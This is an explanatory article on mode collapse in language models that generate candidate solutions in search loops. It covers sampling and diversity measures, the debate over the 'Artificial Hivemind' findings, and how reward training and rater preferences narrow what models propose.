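# Mode collapse in language models that generate candidate solutions, and whether prompting can overcome it

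## Language models as proposers in a search loop

A large language model is a program that continues text one small piece at a time. Engineers and scientists now use such models to search for better solutions to hard problems, such as a faster program or a mathematical object larger than any on record. The model writes a candidate solution, a scorer rates it, and the rating shapes what the model writes next. The search depends on candidates that differ in ways that matter, but a model that could produce hundreds of kinds of solution tends to produce a few kinds over and over, a pattern researchers call mode collapse. Whether asking the model for something different helps depends on the cause of the collapse, which is hard to identify without knowing how the model and the search work.

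*AgentDiscover* (Farahbakhsh, Sela and colleagues, 2026) describes an architecture that most of these systems share. A search algorithm picks past candidates to show the model, which acts as the proposer and writes a new candidate from them. An evaluator scores the result, and the system records it for later use. This cycle, called the search loop, repeats hundreds or thousands of times.

### One turn of the loop

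Making a GPU program faster is an example of a search problem. A GPU is a chip that performs thousands of calculations at once, and a kernel is a short program that runs on it, for instance to multiply two large tables of numbers. Many different kernels compute the same answer, but they differ in how they divide the work into blocks, how they move data through the chip's memory and what they compute while that data is loading. These choices determine how fast a kernel runs. The design space is the set of all admissible candidates, which here means all kernels that give the right answer.

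At each turn, the search program builds a prompt from one or more earlier kernels in its store, their scores and a description of the task. The prompts that Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) show in *AlphaEvolve* list earlier programs with their scores, then the current program, then a request for an improvement. The model answers with passages to replace and their replacements. FunSearch, an older system also from Google DeepMind, uses a simpler prompt. Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023) explain in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* that it contains two earlier functions in ascending order of score, labelled version 0 and version 1, and ends with the empty header of version 2. To continue the text, the model writes the next function in a series ordered by rising score.

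The model then generates several proposals from the prompt, and the evaluator tests them. In *KernelFoundry* (2026), a framework for GPU kernels, the evaluator compiles each kernel, checks that its output is correct and measures its speed. Suppose the starting kernel takes 100 microseconds and the model returns four revisions. One does not compile. Another runs in 60 microseconds but gives wrong answers, so it scores zero. The other two are correct and take 104 and 91 microseconds.

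The next step is selection, in which the loop keeps some candidates and discards others. The simplest rule keeps only the fastest candidate, here the 91-microsecond kernel, though many systems also reserve places for slower candidates that work differently. The loop saves this kernel and its time in the store, and the next prompt shows it to the model as the program to improve on.

In 2023, FunSearch showed that this procedure can make new discoveries. Its best-known result is a cap set, a collection of points in a grid with three positions along each axis, with no three points on a line. FunSearch found a cap set of 512 points in eight dimensions, larger than any constructed before. Mathematicians know the largest possible size only up to six dimensions. Its successor, AlphaEvolve, writes whole files of code instead of the single short functions FunSearch wrote. AlphaEvolve found a way to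 multiply two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, the first improvement in this setting on the 49 required by Volker Strassen's 1969 method. Vuskovic and Nawalgaria (2025) announced a limited preview of AlphaEvolve for Google Cloud customers and added in July 2026 that it was generally available.

The clearest recent example for GPU kernels comes from the chipmaker NVIDIA. *AVO* (Chen, Ye and colleagues, 2026) describes a seven-day search for faster kernels for attention, the central operation in the networks behind language models. The search tried more than 500 directions and kept 40 versions. The resulting kernels were up to 3.5% faster than NVIDIA's own library and up to 10.5% faster than FlashAttention-4, the leading open-source version, even though engineers had spent months tuning both. On some of the shorter inputs, the gains were too small to distinguish from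 measurement noise.

AVO also differs from the simple description above. A coding agent, a language model that can run tools and test its own work over many steps, carries out the whole turn, including choosing which earlier kernels to consult. AgentDiscover gives its agent similar freedom. So in the newest systems, the model takes over some of the fixed search algorithm's work. These systems still repeat the cycle of proposing and scoring, and a language model still generates the new candidates one token at a time.

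### How a model writes a candidate

A token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one. Given the text so far, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. A sampling program draws one token according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again. A kernel of a thousand tokens therefore takes a thousand draws, each of which depends on all those before it. If the opening lines divide the work in one way, the code that follows is more likely to fit that division. Two runs on the same prompt can draw different tokens at any step, so a single prompt can yield many different candidates.

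The main setting for this process is the temperature, T, which flattens or sharpens the probabilities before each draw. The sampling program raises every probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to one. Suppose the model gives one token a probability of 0.8 and the only plausible alternative 0.2. At T = 1 these probabilities don't change. At T = 2 they become roughly 0.67 and 0.33, and at T = 0.5 roughly 0.94 and 0.06. As T approaches zero, the program almost always picks the top token. Changing the temperature never changes the order of the tokens. A higher temperature gives unlikely tokens more of a chance, whether they lead to good continuations or bad ones.

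The probabilities come from training, which has two broad stages. In the first, developers adjust the model's weights (the billions of numbers that determine its output) until it predicts the next token well across a huge collection of text and code. The resulting base model continues text the way its training text tends to continue, so it may follow a question with an answer or with more questions. In the second stage, post-training, developers turn the base model into an assistant or a reasoner by training it on demonstrations of good answers, on people's preferences between pairs of answers, or on problems where a computer can check the result. Post-training moves probability towards the kinds of output it rewards. A model's spread of candidates therefore reflects both what was common in its training text and what post-training rewarded.

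### Feedback without learning

In most search loops both stages are over before the first candidate appears, and the weights stay as they are for the whole run. This is the deepest difference between a language model and a classical optimiser. Redko, Ivanova and colleagues (2026), in *Prior Knowledge or Search?*, set the two side by side as a pair of update rules. Write x for a candidate, y for the score or error message that comes back, and k for the number of the turn. A classical optimiser holds a search state θ, and its rule is

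xₖ₊₁ = propose(θₖ)
θₖ₊₁ = update(θₖ, xₖ₊₁, yₖ₊₁)

Every score changes θ, and θ is the only route by which the past affects the next proposal. For a language model, θ stands for the weights and has no turn number, because it never changes. What changes is the context c, the text in the prompt:

xₖ₊₁ = propose(θ, cₖ)
cₖ₊₁ = assemble(cₖ, xₖ₊₁, yₖ₊₁)

Here "assemble" is the surrounding software that decides what goes into the next prompt.

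Two standard optimisers illustrate the first rule. CMA-ES, a method for problems whose solutions are lists of numbers, draws candidates from a bell-shaped distribution over the design space, and θ consists of the distribution's centre, width and shape. After each batch of scores, the method moves and reshapes the distribution to cover the area that has been scoring well. Bayesian optimisation estimates the score at every point and how uncertain each estimate is. A common version next tries the point with the highest value of μ + κσ, where μ is the estimated score, σ the uncertainty and κ a constant that the user sets. Unexplored regions have a large σ, so the κσ term favours them. The language model's rule has no such term, so any push towards unexplored regions has to come from the prompt or from the software around the model.

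Showing a model better programs in its prompt leads it to write better ones. Novikov and colleagues tested this by running AlphaEvolve with the same initial program in every prompt, so that the model never saw its earlier successes. The search did markedly worse on both test problems, one about matrix multiplication and one about packing spheres. But a score given as text can influence the model only through associations it learned in training. Redko and colleagues describe a trade-off between classical methods, which start from nothing but adapt to any task, and language models, which guess well early on but cannot change how they interpret feedback. In their experiments, the models mostly searched close to the best candidate so far.

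A few systems retrain the weights during the search, so the second pair of equations does not hold for them. Farahbakhsh and colleagues name ThetaEvolve and TTT-Discover as examples.

### Why anyone wants a strong prior

The probabilities that a model assigns before it receives any score are its prior, a word Redko and colleagues use to mean everything that training left in the weights. The prior also narrows the proposals, so it is not obvious why anyone would build a search on it.

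Nearly all possible texts are useless as solutions. A short kernel might run to 2,000 characters. With about 100 symbols to choose from at each position, there are 10^4000 strings of that length, and hardly any of them compile, let alone compute the right thing, so nobody can find a working kernel by sampling uniformly. Genetic programming, an older method that evolves programs by random change and selection, uses handwritten mutation rules instead. A typical rule picks a random point in the program's structure and grows a random replacement there. The result is grammatical but not necessarily sensible. Novikov and colleagues point out that such rules are hard to design and may miss important properties of the problem, and they use a language model to avoid writing them.

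*Mutation Without Variation* (Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky, 2026) describes the model's contribution as awareness of meaning, which lets it make coherent changes. In a kernel, for example, it might increase the block size and change the memory layout and index arithmetic to match. These three edits are useless separately, and a random mutation would almost never make all three at once.

People want the model to concentrate on candidates that might work. A proposer that did not concentrate at all would be worthless, even though it would score highest on a count of distinct outputs. The problem arises when dozens of approaches might work and the model puts nearly all its probability on two or three of them.

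### What concentration costs

A little arithmetic shows how much this can matter. Sort the candidates into families, where each family shares a principle, the design idea behind it, and differs only in details. Let q be the probability that a single draw from the model lands in one particular family. If the draws are independent, the chance that at least one of n draws lands there is

1 − (1 − q)^n

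With n = 200, the chance that a family turns up at least once is above 99.99% if q = 0.05, but about 18% if q = 0.001. If the best kernel belongs to a family with q = 0.001, about four in five searches will never try its principle, and the log will show no sign of a problem because it will still contain 200 candidates and a steadily improving score.

A candidate in the family must also compile and give correct answers, or it will score zero and selection will discard it. If only one in five attempts at the unfamiliar principle works, the probability per draw drops from 0.001 to 0.0002, and the chance of getting at least one over 200 draws falls from 18% to about 4%. This is a realistic worry, since a model is likely to make more mistakes in the kind of code it seldom writes.

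Drawing many samples can make up for a small q when each candidate takes little compute. A 95% chance of at least one hit requires 59 draws at q = 0.05 and about 3,000 at q = 0.001. FunSearch drew on the order of a million samples from a fast model, enough to reach families far rarer than that. Later systems draw far fewer. Novikov and colleagues report that thousands of samples suffice for AlphaEvolve, which makes it feasible to use around 100 hours of computing to evaluate a single candidate. Farahbakhsh and colleagues allowed at most 100 submitted candidates per run on eleven of their tasks, and 100 draws have less than a 10% chance of hitting a one-in-a-thousand family. Better models have greatly reduced the number of samples a search needs, but with fewer draws, chance is less likely to make up for aproposer's bias toward certain families.

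The formula treats q as a constant, but in a real loop q changes because each turn changes the prompt, and the prompt changes the probabilities. When selection fills the prompt with members of the dominant family, q for every other family may fall further, and once q is close to zero, extra draws help little. Prompting is worth taking seriously as a remedy because q depends on the prompt. A prompt that raised q from 0.001 to 0.01 would raise the chance of drawing a family at least once in 200 draws from 18% to 87%. The original prompt would need about 2,000 draws to reach the same chance.

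## What mode collapse is and how it is measured

Mode collapse occurs when a model concentrates its outputs on a few answers, or a few kinds of answer, even though many others would be valid. A tester can check for it by giving one model the same prompt many times with fixed sampling settings, discarding the invalid answers and sorting the rest into kinds. Let qᵢ be the share of valid answers that belong to the i-th kind, so that the shares add up to one. The model has collapsed on this prompt if a handful of kinds account for nearly all the valid answers while the design space contains many more kinds.

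Measuring diversity requires deciding which candidates count as the same kind, and whether a model appears to have collapsed can depend on that decision. For example, fifty GPU kernels may all have different text but use only six block sizes and one principle. They look as varied as possible when grouped by text, but all the same when grouped by principle. No grouping suits every purpose, so a diversity figure means little unless its author explains how the candidates were grouped.

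### From image generators to language models

In statistics, a mode is a peak in a distribution. The phrase "mode collapse" comes from work on generative adversarial networks (GANs), an older type of image generator. Training a GAN sets two networks against each other. A generator makes images, and a discriminator tries to tell them from real ones. The generator only has to fool the discriminator, so a generator that can draw a convincing 7 may keep drawing 7s and neglect the other nine digits. Each image looks fine by itself, so the problem is only visible when many images are compared.

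The pseudonymous researcher Janus, then at the AI company Conjecture, applied the term "mode collapse" to language models in *Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022). Janus compared OpenAI's base model davinci with text-davinci-002, which OpenAI had trained further to follow instructions. Davinci's answers to the question "are bugs real?" varied widely. Text-davinci-002 replied almost every time that there is no one answer, even at temperature 1, because it often gave its top token a probability above 99%. When Janus asked for a random whole number between 0 and 100, davinci spread its probability fairly evenly, with a slight bump at 42, while text-davinci-002 strongly favoured 97.

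Janus also rewrote the middle of some answers and let text-davinci-002 continue from there. The continuation was consistent with the change for a while, then usually drifted back to the same ending, once word for word. Janus called these endings attractors. If the same happens when a model generates candidate programs, changing an early line won't necessarily lead to a different program.

The post's original title attributed mode collapse to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a form of post-training that rewards a model for outputs people prefer. In *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*, Janus corrected this, reporting that OpenAI had not used RLHF on text-davinci-002. A commenter pointed to OpenAI's account, which describes supervised training on human-written demonstrations and top-rated model outputs. A follow-up post, *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*,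 reports more narrowing in text-davinci-002 than in the RLHF models it covers. RLHF may still have contributed, because the top-rated outputs came mostly from earlier trained models, and OpenAI had not said how it trained those. Janus's observations still stand, but they are poor evidence about the cause.

Some people include a cause in the definition. *Generative AI mode collapse*, a page on the essayist Gwern Branwen's website, defines it as a loss of diversity after post-training. By that definition, a base model can't have mode collapse, however repetitive it is. The broader definition, which leaves out the cause, suits a search better, because missing a family of kernels hurts the search equally whichever stage of training made that family rare.

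### What it is easy to confuse with

*Model* collapse is a different problem that builds up over generations of models, as developers train each new model on text the previous one wrote. *The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) notes that rare kinds of text disappear first. Mode collapse concerns the outputs of a single model. Researchers sometimes confuse the two. For example, *Language Models are Lazy Poets* (Matthews and Hamilton, 2026) cites well-known papers on model collapse as studies of mode collapse. The two can be connected, because training on narrow model-written text can narrow the next model's outputs, but either can occur alone.

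A search can also narrow because of its selection rule. Specialists in evolutionary search call this premature convergence. Suppose a model proposes four families of kernel in equal shares on the first turn, and the loop keeps only the fastest kernel. After twenty turns, every candidate in the store may descend from that kernel, and the store will look like one filled by a collapsed model. To tell the cases apart, an engineer can draw 50 candidates from the opening prompt with no selection. If those vary widely and the candidates from later in the run don't, the loop narrowed the search. Both problems can occur in the same run, and the log alone rarely shows how much each contributed.

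Finally, some convergence is harmless. A model that gives the same answer to 7 × 8 fifty times hasn't collapsed, because no other answer is valid. Late in a search, an engineer may want fifty small variations on the best kernel so far, provided the other families have been tested fairly. Parikh similarly notes that, when comparing models, unusual answers aren't better where there is a right answer or where people mostly agree too. In a search, the harm depends on whether the neglected families contain anything better, and the only way to find out is to score some of their members.

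### Counting kinds

The simplest measure is the number of different kinds of candidate in a sample, but it ignores how evenly the candidates are spread across those kinds. A sample of 50 with 49 candidates of one kind and one of another has a count of two, the same as a sample split evenly into 25 and 25.

Ecologists have the same difficulty with species, and their remedy is the effective number, the exponential of the Shannon entropy of the shares:

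effective number = exp(−Σ qᵢ ln qᵢ)

The exponential of the entropy equals k when k kinds are equally common, and is less when some are rarer than others. An even split between two kinds therefore gives exactly 2. The 49-to-1 split has shares of 0.98 and 0.02, so its entropy is 0.98 × 0.020 + 0.02 × 3.912, or about 0.098, and exp(0.098) is about 1.10. That pool contains two kinds but is only slightly more varied than a pool with one.

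The effective number still doesn't show how evenly the candidates are spread across kinds. It is 2.0 for two equal kinds, but also for one kind with 85% of the candidates and six kinds with 2.5% each. Reporting the largest share next to the effective number distinguishes these two cases.

d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR*, use a different formula. (RLVR, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, is post-training on problems whose answers a computer can check.) They calculate the chance that two correct answers to the same problem are of different kinds:

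1 − Σ qᵢ²

The pairwise measure is about 0.04 for the 49-to-1 split and 0.5 for the even split. They object to counting distinct correct answers because the count rises with accuracy. Suppose one model is right 30% of the time and divides its correct answers evenly among three kinds. In eight draws it will produce 1.7 distinct correct answers on average. A second model that is always right, but gives one kind 85% of the time and each of the other two 7.5%, will produce 1.9. The second model has the higher count although its answers are far more concentrated. The pairwise measure correctly rates the first model as more diverse, at 0.67 compared with 0.27.

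All these measures describe only the sample, not the design space. Small samples miss most of the rare families, and no formula applied to the sample can show how many are missing. d'Aliberti and colleagues built a benchmark, ModeBench, to avoid this problem. Each problem in it has several correct solutions, such as different valid colourings of a graph, and a program checks each answer and identifies which solution it is. Each type of problem also has a list of known solutions to compare the sample with, though some lists are incomplete.

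### Measuring similarity

No program can sort metaphors or product ideas this way, so researchers often measure similarity instead. An embedding model converts each text into a vector, a long list of numbers, in such a way that texts with related meanings tend to point in similar directions. The cosine similarity of two vectors is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. The usual summary is the mean over all pairs, which *Beyond the Hivemind* (2026) gives for N responses with vectors v₁ to v_N as

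mean similarity = 1/(N(N − 1)) × Σᵢ≠ⱼ (vᵢ · vⱼ)/(‖vᵢ‖ ‖vⱼ‖)

A high mean pairwise similarity indicates that the candidates in a pool are mostly alike. But the mean doesn't show which candidates resemble each other, and a few unusual ones barely change it.

Friedman and Dieng keep more of the pattern in *The Vendi Score* (2022). They put the similarities of n items into an n × n matrix K, with ones on the diagonal, and calculate the eigenvalues λᵢ of K/n. Eigenvalues measure how much of the matrix lies along each of its independent directions. Here they are never negative and they add up to one, so Friedman and Dieng treat them like shares:

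Vendi Score = exp(−Σ λᵢ ln λᵢ)

The score runs from 1, when all the items are identical, to n, when they have nothing in common. If two items of the same kind have similarity 1 and two of different kinds have similarity 0, the eigenvalues are the shares of the kinds, and the 49-to-1 split scores 1.10 again. *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) presents it as an advantage over ecologists' measures that the items don't have to be sorted into kinds first. However, the user must choose a similarity function, and a poor choice makes the score a poor measure of diversity. The calculation also gets slow for large pools, because the computing time grows with roughly the cube of the number of items, according to *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* (2026).

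Embedding similarities between answers to the same prompt fall between 0 and 1, so the table below assumes 0.9 for two candidates of the same kind and 0.7 for two of different kinds.

| Pool of 50 candidates | Kinds | Effective number | Chance that two differ (1 − Σq²) | Mean cosine similarity | Vendi Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of one kind | 1 | 1.0 | 0 | 0.90 | 2.0 |
| 49 and 1 | 2 | 1.1 | 0.04 | 0.89 | 2.1 |
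| 25 and 25 | 2 | 2.0 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 2.7 |
| 50 different kinds | 50 | 50 | 0.98 | 0.70 | 5.8 |

Cosine similarity differs by 0.2 between no variety and complete variety. The Vendi Score of fifty entirely different ideas is about 6 instead of 50, because their common topic and format make their embeddings similar. Writing style also affects the results. If a shared style raised the similarity of different ideas from 0.7 to 0.8, fifty different ideas would have a mean similarity of 0.80, the same as fifty ideas split evenly between two kinds without that style.

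Style can also make a model's answers look more unusual than they are. In a pilot for the One-Word Census, Parikh used embeddings to look for models with unusual answers, and Ernie 4.5 was the clearest outlier. On inspection, its distance from the other models came from its wordiness and formatting. When Parikh allowed only one-word answers, Ernie was in the more conventional half of the models.

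### The Artificial Hivemind

The most prominent claim of mode collapse across the industry is based on mean cosine similarity. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, collected 26,070 open-ended requests that people had sent to chatbots. In a sample of 100, a majority of three human checkers judged 89 to be open-ended. The researchers then gave 100 requests from the collection to more than 70 models, and their main analysis covers 25 of these models. Each model answered each request 50 times, with temperature set to 1.0 and top-p set to 0.9, which limits each draw to the most likely tokens that together hold 90% of the probability.

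When a single model answered the same request repeatedly, its answers had a mean similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Answers to unrelated requests typically scored between 0.1 and 0.2. Different models also gave similar answers, with average similarities between pairs of models ranging from 0.71 to 0.82. For each request, Jiang and colleagues took the 50 most similar answers among the 1,250 that the 25 models had produced. These came from about eight models on average. Answers were only slightly more varied when a request allowed more variety. Mean similarity was 0.800 for requests where at least one checker thought more than 20 good answers existed, and 0.837 for the others.

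Jiang and colleagues' best-known example is the prompt "Write a metaphor involving time". They plotted the answers of the 25 models in two dimensions and described two main clusters, one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver.

In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) dispute the two clusters and the meaning of the similarity figures. They generated 9,000 new metaphors on twelve topics with 15 models, and Jiang and colleagues shared answers from 43 of the original models with them.

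A two-dimensional plot can hide much of the structure of vectors with hundreds of dimensions. In the new data, such a plot captured only 25 to 41% of the variation, and three clustering methods all found more than two clusters for every topic. Schaeffer and colleagues also had a language model, Claude Fable 5, read each time metaphor and name what it compared time to. In their own data, 80.5% of the answers compared time to a river and 13.6% to a weaver, with some answers using several images. In the data from Jiang and colleagues, the river appeared in 90.2% of the answers, a thief in 4.5% and weaving in only 3.3%. There was one dominant metaphor with a long tail of rare ones, rather than two clusters. Time was also among the least varied of the twelve topics, which made it a favourable example for the Hivemind claim.

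Even with this correction, the models don't look diverse, because one metaphor in 90% of the answers is more concentrated than two equal clusters would be. The correction matters because the rarer metaphors show that the models can produce alternatives without retraining. Schaeffer and colleagues emphasize this, but the range of rarer metaphors they found depends partly on how the models answered. Of the 750 new answers about time, 132 listed several metaphors, and 26 of the 37 metaphors appeared only in these lists. The effective number of metaphors was 6.23 across all the answers, but 1.86 among the 617 that gave only one. The lower figure is more relevant to a search loop that asks for one candidate at a time.

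The argument about similarity matters more because it affects every study that uses the same threshold. Answers to unrelated requests differ in topic, vocabulary and format, so any sensible answers to the *same* request will look similar by comparison, whoever writes them. A fairer comparison uses two answers to the same request that express different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. Schaeffer and colleagues identified such pairs with a clustering method on 50 requests and with a language model's labels on 15. The median similarity was 0.72 with clustering and 0.70 with the model's labels, which makes a mean of 0.8 much less striking.

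Some of the effect remains. Depending on the method, 20% to 32% of the pairs with different ideas had a similarity above 0.8, compared with 61.2% of all pairs answering the same request in the Hivemind data, roughly two to three times the share. The 61.2% comes from a run with min-p, a sampling rule whose effect on diversity the two groups also dispute, but the share was at least as high with the default settings. Schaeffer and colleagues don't dispute the basic measurement either. Their newer models had a mean within-model similarity of 0.805, in line with the original result.

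Their floor may also be too high. It comes entirely from answers that models wrote, so if models share a style that people don't, that style raises the floor and makes the remaining effect look smaller. They acknowledge this and say that only a comparison with human answers can resolve it. People have compared time to a river since antiquity, so a large group of them might choose the river nearly as often as the models do. Neither study has a usable human sample. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot but suspected that language models had written most of the submissions.

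In October 2026, Jiang and colleagues revised their paper, which now describes two "visually prominent regions" and acknowledges that unrelated answers are not a matched baseline. Both sides' data support the claim that models repeat themselves a great deal, but the 0.8 threshold can't show how much of that similarity comes from repeated ideas.

### Comparisons with people

Other studies include human answers, though not to the Hivemind requests. In *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate*, Dong and Yakura (2026) had native and non-native English speakers write metaphors. They gave the same tasks to three language models, with a persona for each participant based on that person's age, education, first language and other details. They measured how close each metaphor's embedding was to the average of the others. Every pool of model-written metaphors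 was less diverse than every human pool, including the pool from people who had received ideas from an AI. The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, reached 75.3% of the diversity of people working alone. The objection about unrelated requests doesn't apply here because the people and the models had the same tasks, but a style that models share could still account for part of the gap.

Parikh's census measures mode collapse without embeddings. It consists of 96 prompts that each ask for a single word, such as "Name a tree", and Parikh gave each prompt eight times to nearly all of 105 models. Oak made up 95% of the trees named, and the models answered "Pick a word" with "serendipity" 46% of the time.

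For 20 of the categories, Parikh could compare these answers with published surveys of people. The most common answer made up 69% of the models' answers on average and 36% of the people's first answers. On 14 categories with fuller human data, Parikh used only each model's most frequent answer, so that each model and each person counted once. The effective number of answers was 2.2 for the models and 8.9 for the people. The comparison isn't exact because the people were American students around 2004 and had to list as many examples as they could. But the wording of the task is unlikely to explain a gap this large, and writing style can't explain it because each answer is one word.

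Matthews and Hamilton found the same pattern as in the river metaphors, a few very common choices and a long tail of rare ones, in a much larger set of 1.1 million poems by 16 models. Every model used the word "light" in more than 40% of its poems. The most common 1% of rhyming pairs made up 31% to 50% of each model's rhymes, compared with 12% in a collection of published poems by people. Yet even the model with the smallest range rhymed 3,794 different words. The human collection had only 1,442 poems and a different mix of types, so the gap between models and people is only a rough estimate, but the evidence for the long tail doesn't depend on that comparison.

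### Models from 2026

Researchers disagree about whether newer models' outputs are becoming less diverse. In *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?*, Patel, Crossman and colleagues (2026) measured embedding similarity across three years of releases, using the Hivemind requests and a test that asks for unusual uses of everyday objects, and found a statistically significant fall in diversity over time. Parikh measured how far each model's one-word answers departed from those of all the others. The GPT, Gemini, Grok and Qwen families became more conventional from release to release, while several fifth-generation Claude models became less so. When Parikh compared only models of similar size, no clear trend remained across the six main families. The embedding result could partly reflect models' writing styles becoming more alike, which one-word answers can't show.

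The models of autumn 2026 repeat themselves heavily. Parikh reports the number of different answers a model gave as a share of its tries. For eight tries at the same prompt, that works out to about 1.6 different answers for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, 1.7 for GPT-6.1 Sol, and 1.4 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1. Microsoft's Phi-4, the most unconventional model in the census, gave about five, though some of its rarer answers didn't fit the category. These figures are for the models as their providers serve them, and the providers of the GPT and Claude models appear to ignore the temperature users request.

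ModeBench is closer to engineering than tests with one-word answers, because its problems include short Python programs and planning under constraints. d'Aliberti and colleagues tested seven frontier models on it, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3. All seven had an effective number of solutions below 1.5, on problems with up to 355 known solutions. On the harder graph-colouring problems, GPT-5.6 Sol was right in all 1,024 attempts, but eight attempts at the same problem produced only 1.16 different colourings on average.

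On the first three levels of difficulty, the frontier models answered 99% of the questions correctly, and the chance that two correct answers differed was 0.23. For the most varied small model, which has fewer than two billion weights, that chance was 0.57, but the model answered only 27% of its questions correctly. Neither is ideal for a search loop, because most of the small model's draws are wrong and most of the frontier models' draws repeat solutions the loop already has.

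## How training narrows what a model proposes

Much of the narrowing happens in post-training. Olmo 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, is useful for studying this because its developers published the training data and a copy of the model after each stage. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) drew 16 answers per prompt from these models. The average Vendi Score, a measure of diversity, was about 3.4 for the base model and 1.8 for the finished assistants. Different researchers blame the mathematics of reward training, the people who rate answers, the demonstrations or the training text. The cause matters for prompting because a prompt can't recover variety that training has removed from the weights.

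### What reward training aims for

In the reward stage of post-training, the model writes answers, a scorer gives each one a reward, and developers adjust the weights to make well-rewarded answers more likely. The scorer may be a program that checks the answer, or a reward model, a second network that predicts which answers people prefer. Developers usually subtract a penalty for drifting away from the starting model, which helps keep the text coherent. Write π_ref(y) for the starting model's probability of answer y, π(y) for the trained model's, and R(y) for the reward. Training then tries to maximise

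average reward − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref), where KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ π(y) ln[π(y)/π_ref(y)]

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is zero when the two models agree exactly and grows as they move apart. The constant β sets the strength of the penalty.

This problem has an exact solution. Combining the two terms gives −β Σ π(y) ln[π(y) / (π_ref(y) exp(R(y)/β))], which is largest when π(y) is proportional to the denominator:

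π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y) exp(R(y)/β)

In a perfectly trained model, each answer's probability is its original probability multiplied by a factor that depends only on the reward, with the results rescaled so they sum to 1. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) use this formula in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* to argue that narrow outputs are often optimal under the objective developers set, so optimizing that objective better wouldn't prevent them.

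GX-Chen and colleagues start with the case of unequal rewards. If the starting model is equally likely to give two answers, the trained model's ratio between them is exp(ΔR/β), where ΔR is the difference in reward. If two kernels earn rewards of 1.0 and 0.9, the better one becomes 2.7 times as likely as the other at β = 0.1. The ratio is about 22,000 at β = 0.01 and more than 10⁴³ at β = 0.001, a value they describe as common. A reward difference that might be noise in the scorer is enough to effectively eliminate one answer.

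The answer that survives training may not be the one the base model proposed most often. If the 0.9 kernel started out 99 times as likely as the 1.0 kernel, the two would end up equally likely at β = 0.1/ln 99, or about 0.022. Strengthening the penalty by raising β above that value makes the 0.9 kernel more likely than the 1.0 kernel, and lowering β does the reverse. Both keep a substantial share of the probability only in a narrow range of β around that value.

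A program that checks answers typically gives 1 to every correct answer and 0 to the rest, so the rewards for two correct answers are often exactly equal. The exponential factor then cancels, and the ratio between their probabilities stays what it was in the starting model, whatever the value of β. Suppose the starting model writes a correct kernel of the usual kind 29.9% of the time, a correct kernel of a rare kind 0.1% of the time, and something wrong otherwise. Perfect training with a weak penalty would remove nearly all the errors and leave about 99.7% and 0.3%, still a ratio of 299 to 1. This ideal result would help a search, because the rare kind would be more than three times as likely per draw, and its chance of turning up in 200 draws would rise from 18% to about 49%.

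Real training runs do worse than this ideal. GX-Chen and colleagues trained a three-billion-parameter model to output either 1 or 2, with the same reward for both. The formula predicts that the model will keep its original ratio of 1s to 2s. Across a range of penalties and random seeds, all but one of the ordinary runs ended up giving a single answer, usually 1, which the base model already preferred. The formula describes where training should end, but the result evidently also depends on the steps training takes to get there.

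Researchers have proposed two reasons why training causes mode collapse. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* attributes it to maximising average reward itself, because of how this changes the model's probabilities during training. In the simplest version, the model learns only from answers it happens to sample, so the more common of two equally good answers gets more reinforcement and becomes even more likely than the other. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points to the limits of the network. If no setting of the weights can produce the ideal mixture of correct answers, training with a weak penalty may move the model towards a mixture it can produce, such as one correct answer given almost every time. The paper presents this as a qualitative prediction. The two mechanisms could easily operate together.

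### Raters who prefer familiar text

When the reward comes from people's preferences, another bias enters. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, trace mode collapse to typicality bias, the tendency of raters to prefer familiar text over equally good unfamiliar text. Psychologists have long found that people like things they have seen before and judge easily read statements more favourably. A reward model that learns from such raters will reward familiarity as well as quality. Zhang and colleagues write the reward for answer y to prompt x as

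r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α ln π_ref(y | x) + ε(x)

Here r_true is the answer's real quality, α is the strength of the bias, and ε is noise that depends only on the prompt. The base model's log-probability is a proxy for familiarity, since a base model gives high probability to the kind of text most common in its training data.

Putting this reward into the formula for π* produces a factor of exp(α ln π_ref/β), which is π_ref raised to the power α/β. The noise is the same for every answer to a prompt, so it disappears in the rescaling. The result is

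π*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x)^γ exp(r_true(x, y)/β), with γ = 1 + α/β

Any positive α makes γ greater than 1, which sharpens the base model's distribution even among answers of identical quality. Suppose the base model gives three equally good answers probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%. If α is four times β, then γ = 5. Raising the probabilities to the fifth power gives 0.03125, 0.00243 and 0.00032, which rescale to about 92%, 7% and 1%. The effective number of answers falls from 2.8 to 1.4. The effect is equivalent to sampling at a temperature of 1/5, except that it applies to whole answers instead of single tokens.

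To test for the bias, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They found 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings, then checked whether a base model's probabilities predicted which answer people had rated more helpful. They estimated α at 0.57 using Llama 3.1 405B as the base model and 0.65 using GLM 4.5, each with a standard error of about 0.07. When one answer's advantage in familiarity grew by one standard deviation, its odds of being rated more helpful rose by a factor of 1.42 to 1.47. A broader analysis of 28,283 pairs, which adjusted for differences in correctness, gave an α of 0.46 to 0.49.

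They also tested five smaller base models on four preference datasets. The models gave the preferred answer the higher probability in 52% to 62% of pairs, depending on the model and dataset, where chance would give 50%. GPT-4 made the judgements in one of these datasets, so the results from that dataset aren't evidence of human preferences.

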